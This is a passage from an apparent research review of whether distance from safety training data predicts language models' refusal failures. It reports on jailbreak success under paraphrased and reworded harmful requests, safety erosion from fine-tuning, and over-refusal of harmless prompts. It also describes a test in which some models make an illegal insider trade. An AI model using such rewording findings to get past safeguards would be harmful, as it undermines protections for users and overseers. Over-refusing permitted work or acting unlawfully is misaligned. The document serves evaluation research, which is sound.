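| Model | Original requests answered, of 100 | Successful close paraphrases, per 1,000 | Successful looser rewordings, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 15 | 19 |
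| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 25 | 45 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 182 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 | 264 | 123 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 357 | 95 |

The three models that refused every original request were more vulnerable to the looser rewordings than to the close paraphrases, while the other three were much more vulnerable to the close paraphrases. A sensible explanation from Addepalli and colleagues is that a model that never learned to refuse a request will also answer close variations of it. Distance from the original request is therefore informative only if the model refuses the original.

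The differences for the first three models are small compared with the variation between requests. If we treat the 100 requests as independent, the difference is clear for Qwen, borderline for GPT-4o and well within what chance could produce for Gemma. A separate graph for GPT-3.5 contradicts the table, showing the looser rewordings succeeding about twice as often as the close paraphrases. The researchers might have counted successes differently in the two places, but the contradiction makes the GPT-3.5 result hard to rely on.

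Their headline figures also depend heavily on the number of successes required. For GPT-4o and the looser rewordings, 89% of requests counted as broken if one success in 1,000 replies was enough, 68% if ten were required, and 8% if 100 were. The one-success figure is sensitive to errors by the automated judge, because a single false alarm among the 1,000 replies can make a request appear broken.

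A much larger test of rewording gave mixed results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared harmful prompts built from a main template with prompts built from paraphrases of it, in 60 languages. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the paraphrases succeeded less often overall against six of seven models. On prompts from WildGuard, paraphrasing raised the success rate. The paper suggests this is because WildGuard's prompts surround the request with a long adversarial framing, which a paraphrase changes. If so, the effect of rewording depends more on which part of the prompt changes than on how much of it does.

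Very small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model refuses it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures how often models give contradictory decisions on harmless prompts that mean nearly the same thing. Any smooth measure of meaning will place such prompts at almost the same distance from the training data, so that distance can't predict which of them a model will refuse.

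### Harmless prompts near harmful training data

If refusals spread to nearby prompts, some harmless ones should get refused too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the parts of harmful training prompts that cause this. They asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful aim from each prompt and keep everything else, and they call what is left a "refusal trigger". For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally.

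They then reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. The first level changed only the wording, and the third dropped details such as the cabinet. The table shows how often two models refused these harmless prompts before and after safety training on a mix of harmful and harmless examples. The Llama 3 model started without most of its usual refusals, while the Llama 2 model already had some safety training.

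| Harmless prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

After training, both models refused less often as the prompts got further from the triggers. But Llama 2 also showed this pattern before training, presumably because the later rewordings sound more innocent. The better measure is therefore how much training raised each refusal rate. For Llama 3, the increase shrank from 68 percentage points for the triggers to 43 at level 3, which is good evidence that distance matters. For Llama 2, the increases were 45, 50, 47 and 29 points, so only the largest change of wording made a clear difference.

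When the researchers trained Llama 3 only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused between 96% and 100% of the prompts at every level, so there was little variation in refusals for distance to predict.

Xue and colleagues also measured distance inside a model. They took ordinary user questions from the Koala collection, found the triggers closest to each one, and averaged the cosine similarities across the later layers at the prompt's final token. Questions the model wrongly refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This held whether they used the five nearest triggers or up to 20.

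The paper's description suggests that the activations came from the model after safety training. If so, the result is weaker than it looks, because prompts that the model refuses should have similar activations in the late layers, even if their activations differed before the training. The distances would then partly reflect the refusals they are meant to predict. Measuring the same distances in the model before safety training would avoid this problem.

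The researchers then used the triggers as training examples with helpful answers. Training on just 248 trigger-based examples reduced wrongful refusals far more than training on about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Llama 3 refused 57% of the Koala questions after training on the general instructions, but 21% after training on the trigger-based examples. Compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

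This supports the idea that nearby harmless examples are the most useful. But some of the improvement must have another cause. The model trained with Alpaca also refused 96% of school maths problems, and the new examples cut this to 1%. Maths problems have almost nothing in common with filing cabinets and stolen documents, so closeness to the triggers hardly explains why the model refused them.

### When later training weakens refusals

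Distance may also affect how well refusals survive later fine-tuning, which can weaken them even when the new data are harmless. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether this weakening depends on how similar the new data are to the safety training data.

They started from Llama 2 base models so they could choose the safety data themselves. They selected three sets from 7,774 harmful prompts with safe replies: the examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, and a random set. They measured similarity with activations from a model that had no safety training. The table shows how often models trained on 5,000 safety examples gave harmful replies.

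| Later fine-tuning | 7B model, most similar | 7B model, least similar | 13B model, most similar | 13B model, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| 100 requests for lists | 74.3% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 48.7% |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 39.0% | 35.7% | 80.3% | 70.0% |

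In seven of the eight comparisons after fine-tuning, the model whose safety data resembled the new data gave more harmful replies. The largest gap was 10.3 points. This agrees with the kernel argument, because learning to comply with one prompt should change the replies to similar prompts the most. So a model may at first reply more safely to test prompts close to its safety data, but fine-tuning it on data that resembles its safety data may also do more damage.

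The evidence is fairly weak, however. The 13B models already differed by 6.4 points before the later fine-tuning, and three of their four gaps afterwards were smaller than that. For the 7B models, which started almost equal, the three gaps in the expected direction were 2.6 to 5 points. Most of the percentages fit a test of 300 prompts, where differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The random set should also fall between the other two, but with Alpaca it often gave the worst result.

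Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness varied among five models fine-tuned in much the same way. Chang and colleagues found that models trained on identical data can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

The way Hsiung and colleagues selected the safety examples may also be a problem. They used activations from the end of each *reply*, so the most and least similar sets may differ in how the replies refuse as well as in what the prompts ask. A long, helpful refusal might resemble ordinary instruction data more than a short apology does, and the two might also survive later training differently.

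Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without making harmful prompts harder to recognise. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, yet a simple classifier could still use the models' activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. A distance based on those activations could therefore still identify a prompt as harmful but miss that the model no longer refuses it.

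### Similarity and accuracy outside safety

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) had already tested a similar idea on ordinary tasks. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, they asked whether models do better on tests that resemble their pretraining data. They measured resemblance using word frequencies, embeddings and perplexity, across two large pretraining datasets and a range of language tests.

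Similarity to the pretraining data did predict accuracy when the researchers changed it by translating the same task's questions. Translating the questions from English into other languages made them less like the mostly English pretraining data, and accuracy fell, generally gradually as more of each question was translated. But across different tasks, the researchers found no reliable relationship between similarity and accuracy. Within a task, the questions that a model got right were also no closer to its pretraining data than those it got wrong.

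In a part of the study that is closer to safety training, Yauney and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several language tasks and measured how close each test question was to the *fine-tuning* data. Accuracy did not correlate with this similarity either. The similarity measures also gave inconsistent results, so researchers could reach a different conclusion just by choosing another measure.

A simple example in the paper shows why similarity to the pretraining data isn't enough to predict performance. A model can learn to tell whether an online post came from a cycling forum or a computer science forum. But it does no better than guessing at whether someone wrote the post before or after noon, even though the text is equally similar to the pretraining data.

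These results don't rule out a relationship. The comparison across tasks used few tasks and a strict significance threshold, so even a correlation of −0.67 between difference in word frequencies and accuracy was not significant. Yauney and colleagues also point out that all their tests may have been so similar to the pretraining data that the remaining differences didn't matter.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. On a test of sketches, CLIP correctly classified 35% of those with no similar image in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. The researchers then retrained CLIP without 8.3 million images that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet, a smaller and older training set. Its accuracy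 on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%.

Similarity therefore predicted which sketches CLIP would get right, but the most similar images were not the main reason it did well. One likely explanation is that a sketch with a near-copy online tends to show a common object in a common style, which would be easy to recognise even without the near-copy. Similarly, a model may refuse a familiar harmful request because the safety data contain a close match, or because such requests are usually blunt and easy to recognise.

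Removing safety data and retraining would help to separate these explanations. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this for a guard model, leaving out all examples of four randomly chosen risk topics. Accuracy on three of the topics was about the same as with full training, but on copyright violations it fell to 62.2%. Requests that violate copyright often look like ordinary writing tasks, so the guard model may have learned little about them from examples of other harms. A new topic therefore doesn't always cause failures, but the experiment removed data by label and didn't measure how close the remaining examples were to the omitted topics.

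*k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain when distance is useful. It reports more than 42,000 experiments in which a model trained on one set of images learned a task on another. The distance between the two sets was a poor guide to final accuracy when both the images and the task changed, but a better one when only the kind of image changed. Distance was also good at predicting how much the earlier training had helped, compared with starting from scratch.

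For refusals, this suggests predicting how much safety training changes each prompt's refusal rate instead of predicting the final rate. Xue and colleagues' results for Llama 2 show how much this can matter. The best predictor in Sorkhei and colleagues' experiments also used the correct labels, by checking how often an image's nearest neighbours shared its class. An evaluator could similarly check whether a prompt's neighbours in the safety data call for the same decision, to refuse or to answer.

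### What else could cause the failures

Even a strong correlation between distance and failure could arise because distant prompts differ from close ones in other ways, most obviously in difficulty. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, sorted the items in two language tests by several properties and measured how much the models' scores varied as each property increased. Sorting by difficulty gave a standard deviation of 12.5 points on one test and 21.0 on the other. For length it was 1.8 on both, and for perplexity 2.9 and 1.5, not far above the 1.0 to 1.2 for random groups. The comparison favors difficulty, because the researchers estimated it from how well another model predicted the answers. Still, a test that is both newer and harder could produce a large drop in scores that has little to do with newness, and this may be part of why Feng and colleagues' guard models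 did so badly on unfamiliar failures.

A prompt is difficult to refuse correctly when its harmful aim is hard to recognise. An evaluator could estimate this difficulty by asking people, or models trained on different safety data, to judge the same prompts. If they all make more mistakes on the prompts far from the tested model's safety data, that distance is probably not the cause of the tested model's mistakes.

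Severity can create a false relationship too. Models may refuse a request for a weapon more firmly than one for a rude message, and safety datasets may contain more examples of the first kind. Here is an invented test in which distance has no effect at all:

| | Close to the safety data | Far from the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests | 160 prompts, 5% answered | 40 prompts, 5% answered |
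| Mild requests | 40 prompts, 30% answered | 160 prompts, 30% answered |
| All requests | 200 prompts, 10% answered | 200 prompts, 25% answered |

Among prompts of equal severity, the model fails about as often on those near the safety training data as on those far from it. Its overall failure rate is two and a half times as high on distant prompts only because more of them are mild.

In Addepalli and colleagues' results, GPT-4 gave a harmful reply to close paraphrases of eight of the ten requests about malware and hacking, but only one of the ten about physical harm. Comparing rewordings of the same request helps control for this difference by keeping the subject roughly the same, but severity can still vary, since a loose rewording may ask for something milder. One successful rewording asks how cybercriminals use infected computers for surveillance, which a textbook on computer security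 might well explain.

Length mattered little in Kovatchev and Lease's tests, but jailbreaks vary in length far more than ordinary test questions do. Addepalli and colleagues' original requests averaged 86 characters and their looser rewordings 101, so length is unlikely to explain their results. The other attacks they examined had average lengths ranging from 193 to 2,182 characters. An evaluator comparing all these attacks could mistake an effect of length for an effect of distance, especially since length also changes a prompt's embedding.

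Prompts that the model can't understand may hide a real relationship between distance and harmful replies. The rate of harmful replies could rise as requests move further from familiar language, then fall when the model no longer understands them, so a straight line through the results could be almost flat. The replies can also become too garbled to judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose incoherent replies made automated safety ratings unreliable. Setting incoherent replies aside would keep them from counting as successful refusals.

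## How much could any distance computed from the data explain?

Developers usually train a large model only once, so they can't see whether a second training run on the same data would fail on the same prompts. If the second model failed on different prompts, no distance computed only from the prompts and the data could fully predict both models' failures, because the distance would be the same for both. Chang and colleagues measured how much the failures change from one run to the next.

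### Training the same model again

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models, each pretrained on one of 25 datasets. The datasets differ in their sources and in how the developers filtered and mixed the text. For each dataset, DataDecide has three models with 1 billion parameters, which differ only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training text. They gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. All 150 models therefore learned to refuse from Tülu 3's safety data.

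The test had 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, with 2,000 from WildJailbreak's test set and 1,212 from HarmBench. The researchers correlated the models' non-refusal rates on these prompts. Twenty replies per prompt give only a rough estimate of a rate, so the researchers also corrected the correlations for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
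| The same base model and safety data | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data and safety data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Only the safety data | 0.779 |

The three kinds of pair came in this order for all 25 datasets. Using the same seed raised the correlation only slightly. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and data order, models from the original and the repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset. The repeated runs' weights already differed after the first training step, probably because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. A distance that took the order of the training text into account would therefore explain little more.

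Researchers had seen similar variation outside safety. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments on artificial tasks in which every run scored above 99% on familiar examples, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% in the most variable case.

### An upper limit of about 0.90

Chang and colleagues do not discuss distance measures, but their correlations imply a limit on how well such a measure could work. For *n* pretraining runs on the same data, let *z*ᵢ be run *i*'s non-refusal rates, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the test prompts. Let *d* be any score computed from the prompts and the data, rescaled the same way. The correlation between the score and run *i*'s non-refusal rates is then the average of *d* × *z*ᵢ over the prompts.

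1. The score is the same for every run, so averaging its correlations with all the runs gives the average of *d* × *z̄* over the prompts, where *z̄* is the mean of the runs' rescaled rates.
2. That average equals the correlation between *d* and *z̄* multiplied by the standard deviation of *z̄*. A correlation is at most 1, so the average can't exceed the standard deviation of *z̄*.
3. The variance of *z̄* is the average of all *n*² correlations between runs, including each run's correlation of 1 with itself. If two different runs correlate at *r* on average, the variance is 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*.

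As the number of runs grows, this variance approaches *r*, so

average correlation between the score and a run's failures ≤ √*r* = √0.811 ≈ 0.90.

The only score that reaches this limit is the average failure pattern of many runs. Squaring the limit gives 81%, so at least 19% of the variance in a typical run's failures remains unexplained. The limit applies to any formula that uses only the prompts and the data, including a classifier trained on them.

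The last step assumes that any two new runs on the same data would agree about as well as the measured ones. This matters because each dataset has only three runs, and the limit for exactly three runs would be 0.93. The assumption seems reasonable, since the average correlation between runs was between 0.773 and 0.839 for every dataset, which gives limits between 0.88 and 0.92.

Neuroscientists use the same calculation when they compare predictions with noisy brain recordings. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains that the square root arises because only one of the two sides contains noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) says that the usual estimates assume each recording is a shared signal plus independent noise. For refusals, the "noise" is whatever is specific to one pretraining run, and it is quite stable, because two models built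 from the same base model share nearly all of it.

The limit is an average, so a score can do better than 0.90 on a single run. This could happen by luck, or because an evaluator tried many distances on one model and kept the best.

In practice the limit will often be lower, because evaluators work with measured rates instead of corrected ones. With 20 replies per prompt, the uncorrected correlation between runs was about 0.76, which gives a limit of 0.87. With one reply per prompt, the limit would be roughly 0.6, so a distance that correlates at 0.5 with single replies may be close to the best possible.

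Errors by the guard model that labelled the replies add some uncertainty. With a different guard model as judge, the correlation between runs was 0.842, which gives a limit of 0.92. The judge may also make different models look more alike than they are by mislabelling their replies to the same prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. Without correction for noise, the correlation between runs was 0.479 with their labels and 0.570 with the guard model's labels for the same replies. Inconsistent human labels could also explain the difference, since the two researchers often disagreed.

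### Most of the agreement remains when the pretraining data change

A real distance will probably fall well short of 0.90. Changing the pretraining data as well as the run lowered the correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779. If we treat the gaps between the correlations as shares of the variation in a model's non-refusal rates, they divide up as follows:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
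| Common to models from all the pretraining datasets | 77.9% |
| Particular to the pretraining dataset | 3.2% |
| Particular to the pretraining run | 17.3% |
| Order of the post-training examples | 1.6% |

A score that captured only what is particular to one pretraining dataset could therefore reach a correlation of just √0.032, or about 0.18.

Much of the common part may come from prompts that are hard for every model to refuse. HarmBench's prompts combine 300 requests with 91 jailbreak templates, so Chang and colleagues could estimate how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse. After they subtracted both effects, the correlation between runs on the same data fell from 0.772 to 0.421, and that between datasets fell from 0.741 to 0.365. Two models from the same base model still correlated at 0.946.

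The limit for predicting which *combinations* of template and request succeed is therefore √0.421, or about 0.65. A distance might do better at predicting the full rates if the strong templates happen to lie far from the safety data. But a list of how often each template worked on other models would also identify the strong templates, without any training data, so an evaluator should check whether adding a distance improves on the list alone.

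The common part could also include effects of distance. All 150 models learned from the same safety data, so each prompt is equally far from that data for all of them. The pretraining datasets are also similar, and several are filtered versions or mixtures of others. One of the more unusual datasets keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Models pretrained on it correlated at 0.794 with each other across runs, but at only 0.647 with models pretrained on other datasets. Pretraining data that differ more can apparently have a larger effect on which jailbreaks work than the average of 3.2%.

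The choice of prompts may also hide some of the effect of distance. The researchers removed about 240 of some 6,500 candidate prompts because they overlapped with the post-training data or shared a template with a prompt that did. The results therefore can't show how much a distance would help on a test that still contains near-copies.

### Changing the safety data

The most direct evidence on safety data comes from an additional experiment in which Chang and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Each set contains 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. They repeated the post-training on three base models pretrained on the same dataset and compared the results with those for Tülu 3's safety data.

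| What the two models share | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and Tülu 3's safety data, but different runs | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| The same base model, but different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

The researchers had predicted that two models trained from the same base model on different safety data would agree more closely than models from two different pretraining runs. But the correlation between the first pair was 0.558, far below the 0.814 between different runs. Changing the safety data altered which prompts got through more than a new pretraining run did. They therefore limit their main conclusion, that the pretraining run matters much more than the data, to models with the same post-training.

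A general measure of how hard a prompt is to refuse gives the same score whichever safety data a developer uses. If the two sets of safety data are typical of many others, its correlation with a model's failures could average at most √0.470, or about 0.69. A score that also used the safety data could reach about 0.90. Two sets are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap suggests that a good measure of distance from the safety data could add a lot.

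The difference between the two groups of prompts also fits this idea. Tülu 3's safety data include WildJailbreak's training examples and the replacement data do not, so switching to the replacement data probably increased the distance between the WildJailbreak test prompts and the safety data. The models' failures changed most on those prompts. On the HarmBench prompts, changing the safety data mattered less than changing the pretraining run.

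However, nobody measured the distances in this experiment. The two sets of safety data also differ in other ways, such as the 10,087 refusals of harmless prompts that are in Tülu 3's data but not in the replacement data. All the models later went through the same preference training, which still included some of the removed prompts. This may have made the effect of the change look smaller.

### Which prompts fail, and how often

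The correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across prompts shows whether they tend to fail on the same prompts, but not whether they fail equally often. If one model's rate were ten percentage points higher on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1.

The pretraining data seem to matter much more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. They explained 49% of the variance in the 150 models' average non-refusal rates, compared with about 3% of the variation in which prompts failed. The pretraining run explained another 32% of the variance in average rates, and the order of the post-training examples explained the remaining 19%. A score for each pretraining dataset could therefore correlate with individual models' average rates at up to √0.49, or 0.70.

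This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 datasets. The 95% interval for the 49% runs from 12% to 70%, which puts the limit between 0.35 and 0.84. With the second guard model as judge, the dataset's share fell to 23% and the run's share rose to 49%. The evidence that data predict average failure better than they predict individual failures is therefore suggestive at best.

The differences between datasets are also small. Their average failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically lay 3.4 points from its dataset's average. When Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets using one model from each, 23.4% of the rankings reversed the ranking from all six models. Using three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the typical error to 2.0 points. A study relating distance to average failure rates would need several runs per dataset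 or far larger differences between datasets.

Changing the safety data had a much larger effect on the average non-refusal rate, which fell from 49% to 25%. It also fell with two other pretraining datasets, from about 52% to 36% and 38%. The models refused more jailbreaks with the replacement data, even though it included no examples from the source of most of the test prompts. The researchers had expected the models to fail more often.

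One possible reason is that WildJailbreak pairs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones with helpful replies, which teaches a model to answer prompts in that style. Whatever the reason, a distance can help predict which prompts will get past a model's safety training but still mispredict whether new safety data will make the model safer overall.

### What the tested model can add

The limit of 0.90 does not apply to distances that use the tested model's own activations, because the activations differ between runs. Chang and colleagues examined one such measure, the position of a prompt's activations along the model's "refusal direction", which is the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions.

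One experiment shifted a model's activations while it was answering, so that each prompt had the same relative position as in a model from another run. Over 12 pairings, the shift closed an average of 49% of the gap in agreement, where 100% would mean the two models agreed as closely as two models from the same base model. In a check on three of the pairings, giving the positions to the wrong prompts made the models agree less than before the shift. About half of what distinguishes two runs therefore depends on a single number per prompt, at least for models of this size on one pretraining dataset.

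That number comes from the finished model. The researchers had almost no success predicting the run-specific failures from the base model, before any safety training.

### Would larger models agree more?

All these models are small by current standards. The correlation between runs was somewhat lower in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters (0.784 and 0.770) than in the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same dataset. Those values give limits of about 0.89 and 0.88, but three sizes are too few to show a trend. All the models also come from one family and went through nearly the same post-training. The researchers tried the replacement safety data on nine base models in total, pretrained on three closely related datasets.

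The limit may be higher for larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. However, two models can give similar probabilities to ordinary text and still refuse different jailbreaks.

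Testing this directly would take a lot of computation. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs in *PolyPythias* for studying the effects of the seed, but the largest model has only 410 million parameters, and none was trained to refuse. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

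## What can be measured when the safety training data are secret?

Chang and colleagues could swap one set of safety data for another because both were public. The developers of the most widely used models keep their safety data private, so only they can compute how far a test prompt is from it. Outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose, public data that may resemble the private data, or the model's behaviour.

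### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data as "diverse datasets" that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. It also says the model worked through "a large and varied set of examples" of how OpenAI's rules for model behaviour apply. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a "proprietary mix" of web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Post-training aims to instil the values in Claude's constitution, and hired workers help by comparing replies, evaluating safety and attempting attacks. An evaluator can't tell from these descriptions whether a particular request was in the data.

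The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, but providers need not list individual items or give the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of text in one of three very broad ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens, so 100,000 safety prompts would make no visible difference.

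OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and says that other models may generate synthetic examples for safety and other purposes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl, along with unnamed "specialized datasets" from sites like GitHub and Hugging Face, and "prompts and preference data" for reinforcement learning. Public safety datasets such as WildJailbreak are also on Hugging Face, but readers can't tell from the summary which of them, if any, Anthropic used.

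Before enforcement began in August 2026, only four providers had published a summary of their training data, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, got an A and an A+. These grades concern training data in general, so even a high grade doesn't mean outsiders can search a model's safety data.

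Researchers can examine the post-training data of a few open models, including Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and OLMo 2, because it was released with them. Besides the fine-tuning examples that Barbero and colleagues searched, OLMo 2's data include 378,000 examples for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. Downloadable weights alone are not enough. Barbero and colleagues also got Qwen2.5 to produce what looked like post-training text, but they had no published data to check it against.

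### Public data as a stand-in

The obvious workaround is to measure the distance to a proxy, such as Tülu 3's safety data or a collection of public benchmarks. Let *S* be the secret safety data, *P* the proxy, and D_S(*t*) and D_P(*t*) the distances from a test prompt *t* to its nearest neighbour in each. If every item in *P* is also in *S*, then

D_P(*t*) ≥ D_S(*t*).

This holds because the nearest item in *P* is also in *S*, so the nearest item in *S* is at least as close. A test prompt that lies 0.05 from the proxy therefore lies at most 0.05 from the secret data. But the secret data could still contain an exact copy of a prompt that lies 0.45 from the proxy, so a proxy of this kind can show that a prompt is familiar but not that it is new.

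The same reasoning covers the mean distance to the *k* nearest items, since adding items to a reference set can only bring the first, second or tenth neighbour closer. It also covers the share of test prompts with a match within a fixed distance, which the proxy can understate but not overstate. It fails for the mean distance to *all* items. Suppose the secret data hold three prompts, at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from the test prompt:

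| Reference set | Nearest distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| The secret data | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Proxy with only the closest prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Proxy with only the farthest prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Proxy with the farthest prompt and an unused one at distance 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The mean can be too low or too high, depending on which items the proxy includes. Measures that compare whole sets, such as the centroid distance, have the same problem.

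The last row shows a more serious problem: if the proxy contains prompts that the developer never used, even the nearest distance can be too small, making a new prompt look familiar. Benchmarks are particularly risky proxies because developers often deliberately remove them from the training data, as the Tülu 3 team did. An evaluator should therefore report the distance to each public dataset separately. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer trained on a particular dataset can then give a close match in that dataset about 60% weight.

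The developer may not have used a public prompt but may have something very like it. This weakens the guarantee without destroying it, provided that the distance obeys the triangle inequality (going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly). Cosine distance doesn't always obey it, but the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1 does. If every proxy prompt lies within ε of some prompt in the secret data, then

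D_S(*t*) ≤ D_P(*t*) + ε.

Suppose a test prompt lies 0.2 from a proxy prompt, and the developer's secret data contain a paraphrase of that proxy prompt at a distance of 0.3. The test prompt is then within 0.5 of the secret data. In terms of cosine similarity, 0.98 and 0.955 for the two steps guarantee only 0.875 between the test prompt and the paraphrase. With an encoder like ST5-Base, a harmful prompt and its harmless lookalike score about the same. Small gaps between the proxy and the real data can therefore make the guarantee much weaker.

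Calibration can also mislead. Suppose a test prompt lies 0.30 from its nearest neighbour in a sparse proxy, where 95% of held-out prompts have a neighbour within 0.40. The test prompt is ordinary by that standard. But the secret data might be much denser, with 95% of held-out prompts within 0.15 of a neighbour, and the test prompt might lie 0.25 from its nearest neighbour there. The raw distances still satisfy the inequality, but the prompt is unusual relative to the secret data. The guarantee applies only to the raw distance, and the evaluator still has to decide what counts as close.

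Part of the actual training data is occasionally public. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* names seven of the 22 public datasets used to train its detector. When a user named timesler asked for more detail in *Details of training dataset(s)*, the company replied that it balances transparency with confidentiality. Anyone can measure a test prompt's distance to the seven named datasets, and a close match would show that the prompt is close to the training data, unless Protect AI used only part of the matching dataset.

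### Published prompts against fresh rewordings

Another approach is to look for traces of the training data in the model's behaviour. A model that learned to refuse a published prompt by seeing it in training might refuse that prompt more reliably than new rewordings of it.

The rewordings have to be as hard to refuse as the original question, which is difficult to achieve. Addepalli and colleagues produced their looser rewordings by having a model without safety training answer a harmful question, then asking GPT-4o which questions would lead to that answer. The new questions therefore contain details from harmful answers, and the researchers note that these details make a harmful reply more likely. A model could fail on the new questions more often than on the original even if it was trained on neither.

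Their diagram of the problem also places the original question inside the safety data if the model refuses it. This placement can't be used to test whether closeness to the safety data leads to refusals, because it is based on the refusal.

A model trained before the prompts were published can serve as a control. Here is an invented example:

| | Published prompts answered | Rewordings answered | Gap |
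|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained before publication | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Newer model | 4% | 19% | 15 points |

The rewordings are eight points harder even for a model that can't have seen the originals. That leaves seven points that exposure might explain.

This control doesn't work if someone chose the published prompts because they defeated the older model. The older model would then look unusually bad on the originals and better on rewordings, whatever the newer model was trained on. For example, the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test came from automated attackers instructed to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on them are therefore expected.

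Exposure might also make a model *less* safe, according to the aithos blog study *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. The study compared one prompt, published in November 2023, that tempts a model to trade on inside information with 200 rewordings of it. The rewordings came in four groups of 50, ranging from much shorter to much longer, and the study ran each prompt 100 times on eight models. Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, but hardly ever with the much shorter or much longer versions. LLaMA 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.

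The study attributes the failure peaks in Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 to prior exposure to the prompt. A model could learn to make the trade if it is pretrained on the prompt alongside a transcript in which GPT-4 does so. But several results cast doubt on this explanation. Failures also peaked near the published prompt in older models whose training data probably predate it. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length, so length or framing could explain its peak. The study also contradicts itself on LLaMA 3.3, reporting near-perfect refusal of the longer versions in one passage and high failure rates on them in another.

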